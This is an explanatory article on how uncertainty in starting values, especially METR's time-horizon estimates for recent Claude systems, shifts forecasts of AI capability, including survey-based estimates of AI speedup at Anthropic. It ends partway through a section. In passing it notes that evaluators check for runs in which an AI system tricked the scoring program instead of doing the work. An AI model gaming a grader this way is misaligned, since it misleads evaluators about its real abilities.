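# Uncertainty about starting values in forecasts of AI capability and computing power

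## What a starting value does in a trend forecast

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend a trend. A forecaster picks a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, and estimates its growth rate. The forecaster then extends that growth to find the date, or range of dates, when the quantity would reach a chosen level.

A trend forecast has three parts: a starting level, a growth rate and a threshold. A *starting value* is the estimate of the present level, or of the present growth rate, from which a forecaster projects. For AI, even the present level has to be estimated, like the growth rate and the threshold. The estimate is often rough, and evaluators disagree about it.

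### Capability, computing power and speedup

Some forecasts start from measured capability. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system's *time horizon* as the time people typically take over tasks that the system completes with 50% success. METR finds it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and then giving the same tasks to the AI system. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. A second measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from a system's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests.

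*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes another family of forecasting models, which project from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computation used to train AI systems. Their starting value is the amount of computing power in use today, which outsiders mostly have to estimate.

Still others start from a judgement of how much AI already speeds up work. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work, so an uplift of 1 means no speedup. Such figures can rest on little more than opinion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation in which employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, judged themselves on average about 12 times as productive across all their work, not only coding, with its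 best internal system as without AI. The same investigation supplies a starting value for growth. It found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

### Logarithmic scales and the waiting time

When a quantity keeps doubling, its early values are too small to see on an ordinary chart. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5, from August 2025, could complete tasks of about three hours, or about 5,400 times longer. On a chart tall enough for GPT-5, GPT-2's point would be indistinguishable from zero. A logarithmic scale avoids this by giving equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 8 to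 16. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line.

The base-2 logarithm, written log₂, counts doublings. Since 1 must double three times to reach 8, log₂(8) is 3. Similarly, log₂(5,400) is about 12.4, so a little over twelve doublings separate GPT-2 from GPT-5.

Equal distances on this scale are equal multiples of human working time, but not necessarily equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly along the scale, so the problem matters less for forecasts that now start at many hours.

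The waiting time follows from the definition of doubling. Let D be the doubling time. After T months the quantity has doubled T/D times, so it stands at the starting level multiplied by 2 to the power T/D. Set that equal to the threshold, solve for T, and the result is

T = D × log₂(threshold / starting level).

The formula multiplies the number of doublings that remain by the time each one takes, and it assumes that D stays constant. For an index that rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, the calculation involves no logarithm, and the wait is the number of points still to go divided by the points gained per year.

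### A worked example from early 2026

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not a current forecast. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The threshold is 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as one month of full-time work. The doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, an estimate from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results.

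The threshold is 167/12, or about 13.9, times the starting level. Reaching it takes 3.8 doublings, or about 16 months at 4.3 months per doubling.

If the doubling time is held fixed, a start of 5 hours gives a wait of 22 months, and a start of 66 hours gives a wait of 6 months. If the start is held at 12 hours and the doubling time varies across its interval, the wait ranges from 14 to 19 months. Uncertainty about the starting value therefore moves the forecast date about three times as far as uncertainty about the doubling time.

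A single test task can matter as much. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have put the estimate for Opus 4.6 at 8 hours or at 20. With those starting values, the formula gives waits of 19 and 13 months, a slightly wider spread than the full interval for the doubling time produces.

METR has since changed the test. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

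### Errors in the level and errors in the growth rate

The forecaster divides the threshold by the starting level, so if that level is too high by a factor of k, the computed wait is too short by D × log₂(k), where D is the doubling time. This error does not depend on the threshold. A starting level that is twice the true level brings the forecast date forward by one doubling time, whether the forecast concerns tasks that take a month or a century.

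METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which first published the trend, points out that even a tenfold error in the measurements would change the arrival date by only around two years at the seven-month doubling time of that period. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same error would shift the date by about 14 months. A given error in the level moves the date less when growth is faster, but it may be no less important, since the whole wait is shorter too.

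If D is wrong instead, every remaining doubling takes a little more or less time than the forecaster assumed, so the error in the date grows with the number of doublings left. The table extends the example to more distant thresholds, with a month taken as 167 hours.

| Threshold | Doublings left | Central wait | Range from the level interval | Range from the growth interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
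| 1 working month | 3.8 | 16 months | 6 to 22 | 14 to 19 |
| 1 working year | 7.4 | 32 months | 21 to 37 | 27 to 38 |
| 20 working years | 11.7 | 50 months | 40 to 56 | 43 to 60 |

The range from the level interval is 16 months wide in every row. The range from the growth interval widens from 5 months to 10 and then to 16, where it equals the first, at tasks of roughly 16 working years. On these figures, better measurement of today's systems would narrow the forecast for shorter tasks more than a better estimate of the trend would.

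We can check the rule against the reanalysis that supplied the doubling time. It computes time horizons at 80% success under two definitions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from early 2025, these give about 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26. By the rule, the forecast dates should differ by 4.3 × log₂(26), or 20 months. With steady growth, the average dates in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* differ by that amount, both for one-month tasks (February 2029 and October 2030) and for 125-year tasks (December 2032 and August 2034). With accelerating growth, the gaps shrink to 11 and 10 months, because later doublings take less time.

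The example's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months assumes steady doubling, but the same reanalysis found that accelerating curves fit the past data equally well. For 125-year tasks, steady doubling gives a 95% range from mid-2031 to late 2033, while one accelerating curve gives mid-2028 to early 2032. The table therefore understates uncertainty about growth, especially in its lower rows.

### How the errors add up

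Changing one input at a time does not give a full spread of outcomes. For that, forecasters work with the variance, the average squared error. Take the base-2 logarithm of the level, so that errors come out in doublings, and write growth as a rate, 1/D doublings per month. The projected log level T months ahead is the starting log level plus the growth rate times T. Its variance is

variance = S + G × T² + 2C × T + K² × T.

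S is the variance of the error in the starting level, and G is the variance of the error in the growth rate. T² multiplies G because an error in the growth rate accumulates every month. C is the covariance of the two errors, which is positive when overestimates of the starting level tend to come with overestimates of the growth rate. The last term is the accumulated random variation in actual progress, with each month adding a chance gain or shortfall of variance K². The formula assumes that these monthly shocks are independent of one another and of the errors in the estimates.

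Two of the four terms have long been used in technology forecasting. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and derived a forecast variance of K²(τ + τ²/m), where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate growth. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) restates the result, attributing the τ term to future noise and the τ²/m term to error in the growth rate. Neither formula includes S or C, because both treat the latest cost as known exactly. That is reasonable for the price of a solar panel but not for an AI system's time horizon, so a forecast of the time horizon needs both terms.

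Farmer and Lafond also tested the formula by making thousands of forecasts as if from past dates. Errors grew as they predicted the further ahead the forecasts looked, but the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce. Good years tended to cluster, as did bad years. If AI progress follows the same pattern, the K² × T term is too small.

If both intervals in the early-2026 example are treated as roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, S is about 0.90 and G × T² at 16 months is about 0.10, so the starting error accounts for nine-tenths of their sum. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the covariance term would add 0.29, nearly three times the contribution of the growth error.

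### Starting from the newest point or from the fitted line

A covariance of that kind arises easily because forecasters often use the newest measurement twice, once as the starting value and once as evidence about growth. The amount of harm this does depends on how they choose the starting value. They can use the newest measurement itself, or they can fit a straight line through the log levels of many systems and use the line's value today.

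The latest model's estimate can differ a good deal from the trend line. Lee observes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was above the earlier trend line and twice that of the previous leader, released two months before. If the line had been at 8 hours, for example, a forecast starting from the line would have put month-long tasks 19 months away instead of the 16 months forecast from the estimate.

In a hypothetical series of ten AI systems released at equal intervals, every system is measured correctly except the newest, which is measured at twice its true level. A forecaster who starts from the newest point starts one doubling too high. An ordinary least-squares line fitted to all ten points ends only about a third of a doubling too high. Because the high point is at the end of the series, it also makes the line too steep, which adds about 0.05 of a doubling to the error for every further interval.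 Ten intervals ahead, the forecast from the line is 0.9 of a doubling too high. Farmer and Lafond compute growth from the first and last points alone, and with their method the error over the same distance would be 2.1 doublings.

This averaging removes only the errors peculiar to single systems. Kwa and colleagues note that errors in time horizons are highly correlated across systems, since a set of tasks that is unusually easy for AI raises every estimate at once. An error shared by all the systems shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, so they trust the slope more than the level of any one system. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this view. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower the levels by a factor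 of 2.3.

A steadier starting value does not always give a more accurate forecast. Across their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts from the last point beat forecasts from a fitted line on average, most clearly at short range. Stoeldraijer, van Duin and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data*, got a similar result for life expectancy at age 65 in eight European countries. Five years ahead, forecasts that began from the last observed death rates missed by 0.22 years on average, against 0.38 for those that began from fitted rates. The forecasts from fitted rates also varied more from one annual update to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.22 years against 0.16. Forecasts that began from an average of the last five years of observations varied least, at 0.08. In five of the eight countries, recent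 death rates had fallen below the fitted ones, so the fitted rates were already too high when the forecast began.

The choice of starting value therefore depends on why the newest point lies off the line. The line is the better start if the cause is measurement error, but it is out of date if AI systems have really jumped ahead. Forecasts that start from the last point have succeeded for death rates and prices, but those series come from good records, so their departures from trend are mostly real. That success is only weak evidence for using the last point when the measurement's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours.

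Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes having this problem. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Doubling every seven months from 12 hours would give about 35 hours by December, close to Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast of 40 hours. But the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, barely above the January figure, so the measurement alone could not show how much of the jump was real.

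## How the capability of the newest AI systems is measured, and with what error

A forecaster can't judge how much of a jump like Opus 4.6's is real without knowing how METR converts passes and failures on a set of tasks into a number of hours. This method is also why the uncertainty interval tends to be widest for the newest system, the one forecasts start from.

### From timed people to a time horizon

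METR's test consists of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. METR groups similar tasks into 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result, so people and AI systems face the same test.

METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Fithian, who wrote the October 2026 reanalysis with Drew Nguyen, puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR keeps the successful ones and takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n values. For times of 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. Using the geometric mean keeps one slow person from dominating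 the result. METR's Thomas Kwa, in a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

METR has no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks, because nobody tried the task or too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. These gaps are most common among the long tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have measured human times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced this set of tasks.

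The AI system then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. Staff also look for runs in which the system tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability p that the system completes a task of human length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. For each system separately, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

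The same curve gives time horizons at other success rates. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). As of March 2026, METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 were 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.6.

METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on chance by drawing new samples from the existing data. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from each selected family, draws runs from each selected task, and fits the curve again. METR repeats this many times, and the published interval spans the middle 95% of the fitted time horizons.

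### Why the newest system has the widest interval

For most of the systems METR has tested, the interval runs from about half the central estimate to about twice that estimate. Kwa gives Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That estimate used an older, smaller set of tasks. METR reported that on the current set, the upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the central estimate to 2.3 times. A few weeks later, the upper end for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate.

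To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that are too easy for the system and some that are too hard. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to set an upper limit on the estimate. Testers call this a ceiling effect, and it also occurs when an exam is so easy that the best students all score close to full marks.

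The long tasks do little to constrain the estimate. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the formula still predicts a 37% success rate on a 30-hour task, so the set has no tasks long enough that Opus 4.6 nearly always fails them. METR therefore has to locate the 50% point where the curve is nearly flat. If the success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50% and the slope stayed the same, the time horizon would be almost 17 hours.

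More runs would help little, because a system tends to pass a given task every time or fail it every time. Fithian and Nguyen found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from METR's curve if runs were independent. Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of different tasks, and only 31 are 8 hours or longer. A different result on one of them changes the success rate among them by 3 percentage points. This is consistent with Becker's estimate that a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's time horizon to 8 hours or to 20.

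The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided for a related reason. When a bootstrap draw leaves out several of the long tasks that the system failed, little data remains to pull the curve down, and the estimate of h lands far beyond the longest task. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task in the set. A draw is less likely to underestimate h by as much, because the set has plenty of shorter tasks that keep the curve from falling too early.

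In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic system, to its chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives the system's time horizon as 16 hours. On the same day, METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Using those tasks, METR could hardly distinguish a system with a 20-hour time horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon, so 16 hours is a poor central estimate for the start of a forecast.

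Marcus objects that METR's tasks are too easy for Mythos Preview only at the 50% success level, and that plenty of room remains at 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% time horizon at about 4 hours, and METR has many tasks both shorter and longer than that. That makes the 80% figure look like the better starting value, but METR does not measure it independently of the 50% figure. Both come from one curve with two parameters, and Kwa points out that better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% figure. The 80% figure is also more sensitive than the 50% figure to the shape of the curve, since reasonable alternatives raise it by up to 100% for recent systems.

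### Errors that the bootstrap leaves out

The bootstrap covers the uncertainty that comes from METR's particular sample of tasks and runs. METR's Alexander Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, but examined several others in March 2026. Barry worked mainly with Opus 4.6 because its measured capability was then closest to the upper limit of the task set, which made its estimate the most dependent on the assumptions.

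Until 3 March, METR's fitting program mistakenly included a regularization term, a penalty that grew with the square of β and so favoured flatter curves. The penalty raised the 50% time horizons of strong systems and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing it cut the estimates for recent systems by up to 20%.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail trivial ones, and the fitting procedure heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. These failures therefore flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% point. To demonstrate this, Barry changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

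Barry then tried eleven other curves and fitting methods, which lowered the 50% time horizons of recent systems by up to 35%. To compare their accuracy, Barry left out one task family at a time and predicted the results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same β for every system predicted best, although several others, including METR's own, came close. The best predictor gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. The 12-hour figure comes from a curve that predicted slightly less accurately.

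Another worry is that developers could have trained their systems on the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the set. Leaving these tasks out changes the time horizons of most systems by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning optimisation tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between none and half of its runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry notes that Opus 4.6 does well on other optimisation work too. If the drop reflects a general skill at optimisation, the 7-hour figure is no more correct than the 12-hour one, because the two are based on slightly different sets of tasks.

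### Noise in the human times

Barry was least sure about how long the tasks take people. Barry compared people who had done the same task and estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. The factor is 4 for experts' estimates. Combining several attempts reduces the noise, but most of the long tasks have only an estimate.

This noise probably inflates the time horizons of systems that can complete the longest tasks. A task can be among the longest in the set because it really is long or because someone overestimated its length, so the longest tasks are probably shorter on the whole than their labeled lengths. As a rough check, Barry capped every task length at 8 hours, which lowered recent time horizons by 10 to 15%.

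Barry's second check used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which adds noise to the human times to estimate the effect of the noise that can't be removed from them. Barry multiplied the task lengths by random factors of about the size of the estimated noise and refitted the curve, repeating this 200 times at each of several noise levels. A second curve, fitted to the results, shows how the time horizon grows as noise increases. Extending this curve backwards from the real data, by as much noise as the data already contain, gives an estimate for noiseless times. For example, if doubling the noise in this way multiplies the time horizon by 1.56, the corrected figure is the published one divided by 1.56.

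With METR's standard curve, the corrected time horizon for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. Barry estimates that noise could account for 25 to 40% of the original figure. Because one extra dose of noise sometimes left the time horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

The noise correction overlaps with the correction for curve shape. With the same β for all systems, the noise correction lowers the estimate by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. It lowers the estimates from two other curves from about 11 hours to roughly 7. The four corrected results lie within about an hour of one another, much closer than the uncorrected ones. If the SIMEX correction for noise is about right, a starting value of 7 or 8 hours fits METR's data better than one of 12.

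At least one correction would instead raise the estimated time horizons. METR discards the attempts in which people failed, although giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts raises time horizons by 28 to 47%, enough to undo much or all of Barry's noise correction. Kwa agrees about the direction but defends METR's choice, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. How much of the increase a forecaster should accept depends on why those people stopped, which can't be determined from the completion times.

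The table applies each of these changes to Opus 4.6 and to the earlier forecast of month-long tasks, in which the published estimate was a wait of 16 months.

| Change | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 | Wait for month-long tasks | Does the published interval include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different draw of tasks and runs | 5 to 66 hours | 6 to 22 months | Yes |
| Same β for all systems | about 8 h 20 min | 19 months | No |
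| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 20 months | Partly, through the choice of tasks |
| Noise correction (SIMEX) | 7 to 9 hours | 18 to 20 months | No |
| Failed human attempts counted | 15 to 18 hours | 14 to 15 months | No |

None of these changes alone moves the estimate for Opus 4.6 outside its published interval. Removing the public tasks and correcting for noise together lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes, near the bottom of the interval, and gives a wait of 21 months. A forecast that uses the whole interval therefore already allows for errors of this size, unlike one that uses only the central estimate. Most of Barry's corrections suggest that the central estimate is too high.

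When ErnestScribbler included random errors in the human times in the calculation, the intervals widened by only 14%. Errors that affect all the human times in the same direction are more serious. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its peers. Kwa accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR timed. METR also says its task lengths probably overstate the time an expert would need, because the people it timed knew less about each task than someone who does such work every day. The bootstrap cannot account for such bias, because it always draws from the same recorded times.

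### What a doubling means at different lengths

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen dropped this assumption. The simpler of their two statistical models is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t),

where α is the ability of the AI system and β is the same for all systems. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can bend as the data require but can never slope downwards. If f were a straight line, this would be the logistic curve that did best in Barry's comparison. The fitted f departs from a straight line mainly in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes described earlier.

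Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, lets tasks in the same family be hard or easy together, and accounts for the tendency of repeated runs on a task to all succeed or all fail. To test both models, the two statisticians split the families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from six systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the curves are nearly identical for the strongest systems.

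The reanalysis mainly changes how to read the earlier part of the trend. A rise from 4 minutes to 15 is almost two doublings on METR's chart, but success rates changed only slightly on tasks of any length.

Fithian and Nguyen also plotted each system's ability α instead of its time horizon. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published figures with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. Their own time horizon estimates matched less closely. METR's trend line may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown, even where the times it gives in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

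The labels still matter for a forecast because the threshold is a number of hours. The longest task in the set is under 30 hours, so about two and a half of the 3.8 doublings to month-long tasks lie beyond any task METR had tested. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why f should stay straight beyond that range. If it had another flat stretch, AI systems would reach month-long tasks sooner than the formula predicts, and if it had a steep one, they would reach them later.

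### Whether the slope escapes these errors

METR trusts the slope of its trend more than any single time-horizon estimate, partly because its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. Over that range, even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much. Kwa argues that the slope comes out much the same whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds.

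The defence is convincing for the whole record since 2019 but much less so for the last year or two. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. If METR's experts systematically misjudged how long those tasks take people, part of the acceleration the chart shows in 2025 could be an artefact of their estimates.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose that time horizons really double every seven months, but METR's experts have rated all the long tasks at twice their true length. As the leading systems move from the short tasks to the long ones, their measured time horizons double one more time than their true ones. If that move takes a year, the measured doubling time for the year is 4.4 months, close to the recent trend. If it takes six years, the measured doubling time is 6.4 months. By Barry's figures, about half of all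 single expert estimates are wrong by more than a factor of two, but the experts would have to err in the same direction on most of the long tasks to produce this result.

Barry's findings include two errors that inflate the starting level and the growth rate together, which is the positive covariance that the variance formula allows for. The regularization mistake raised the estimates for strong systems and lowered those for weak ones, which made growth look faster than it was. Noise in the human times had no substantial effect on 50% time horizons before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it lowers only the end of the trend.

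ErnestScribbler notes a possible error in the other direction, since METR may have had stronger people do the harder tasks. Their fast times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the growth in capability. METR has not published the data needed to settle this.

### What METR has used since May 2026

METR added no systems to that version of the chart after Mythos Preview. By August, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent systems without a time horizon. METR's next measures avoid the ceiling in different ways.

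The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, which METR proposed in July. It is the amount of spending at which an AI system and human workers would achieve the same improvement. Below that amount, the AI system is cheaper. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Six AI systems, allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

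A contest of this kind has no hardest task, so AI systems cannot outgrow it. The human baseline is still weak, however. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed made by humans costs about $2,500. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI system's estimate of the effort behind each past improvement, and it stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The results are also in dollars and come from a single project, so they cannot extend a trend measured in hours.

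METR's investigation of Anthropic, described earlier, used the company's own version of the ECI, which needs no human completion times, so Cunningham's objection does not apply to it. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This range is a little wider than the interval for the index alone. The estimate is good evidence that progress has sped up, at least at one company and on tasks that are easy to score.

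Some of the newest systems are not public, which is a problem for the index. METR's data included three internal systems that were better than anything Anthropic had released. Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal systems raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A forecaster who sees only public systems would start from a lower level of capability and a slower rate of progress.

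Others have used index scores to estimate the time horizons that METR had stopped publishing. Under a rule of thumb that Naam describes, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a score five points too high would double the estimated horizon. Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's index, that the best available systems can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. No task in METR's set was that long, so the estimate extrapolates the relation between scores and hours beyond the data.

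METR returned to time horizons on 20 November with new tests by Kinniment and colleagues. Progress on automatically scored tasks was still exponential, according to Newsroom America. METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and the AI systems did worse on these. METR's staff found none of the systems' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

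The longer tasks let METR again test the leading systems on work they may fail. But the times humans need for the added tasks are also estimates. Timing several skilled people on a task that takes weeks would be slow and expensive, so error in these times is likely to matter more as the tasks get longer.

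## Why evaluators disagree about where AI stands today

The corrections to METR's method changed the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about two. Published estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work in 2026 differ far more, from a factor of 1.04 to a factor of 12. The people who produced these estimates were often measuring different things, so not all of that range is uncertainty about one number.

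### How much AI speeds up technical work

The lowest figures come from an experiment that METR began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers. Developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had taken part in an earlier experiment needed 18% less time with AI, while the 47 newcomers needed 4% less. Dividing 1 by the share of time still needed gives uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04. Neither result rules out zero effect. For the returning developers, the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more. In the earlier experiment, from the first half of 2025, AI had made tasks take 19% longer.

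METR thinks the new figures are too low because the study tended to miss the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50.

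The missing tasks explain only part of the gap between this result and the higher estimates. If the newcomers held back a fifth of their work, and AI could have done all of that fifth instantly, their true uplift would be 1.3 instead of 1.04. For an uplift of 4, they would have had to hold back about three-quarters of their work, but METR judges that the problem affects only a minority of tasks. The effect of the missing developers is harder to estimate because the experiment has no data on people who never took part.

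Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, relies on judgement instead. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt put the speedup of research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by spring. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave Greenblatt's new guesses of 1.75 times for research engineering and 1.55 times for all of a company's labour. A later private estimate for all AI research labour was 1.7 times.

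Greenblatt has low confidence in these numbers but defines them carefully. The uplift is the value of X at which a company would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or giving them up and having all its staff work X times as fast. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure that same April. The system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the system, reports a geometric mean of 4 from a Slack poll of 130 people. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a median of 2 among staff using Opus 4.6 in February, but fewer than 20 people answered that survey. Greenblatt thinks a true value of 4 is very unlikely. Evidence for it would cut Greenblatt's expected wait for the Automated Coder milestone from 4 years to about 1.3. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose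 its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Anthropic published almost nothing about how it asked the question. The staff may have estimated how much longer their recent work would have taken without AI, which is a different quantity from Greenblatt's. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand. The time saving is large, but the dashboard matters little to the project, and the researcher would probably never have built it without AI.

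METR (2026) measured how much this distinction matters by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while three questions about the value of the work produced gave medians between 1.4 and 2. The same people therefore gave a median answer 1.5 to 2.1 times as high when asked about speed as when asked about value. If the figure of 4 from Anthropic's staff measures speed and shrinks in the same proportion, it corresponds to a gain in value of 1.9 to 2.7, which is much closer to Greenblatt's estimate.

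Even the value figures may be too high. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Seven people in the survey claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to review the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier finding, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

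METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6, for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still thinks surveys are worth running inside AI companies, but it would ask managers about value instead of speed.

Data on output give some support to a higher figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before 2025, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase is still informative because, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree,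 and the argument depends heavily on the new code being as concise.

The twelvefold figure from October came from informal Slack polls and interviews. It was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

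Greenblatt's rough formula for converting one into the other allows a check:

speedup of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓.

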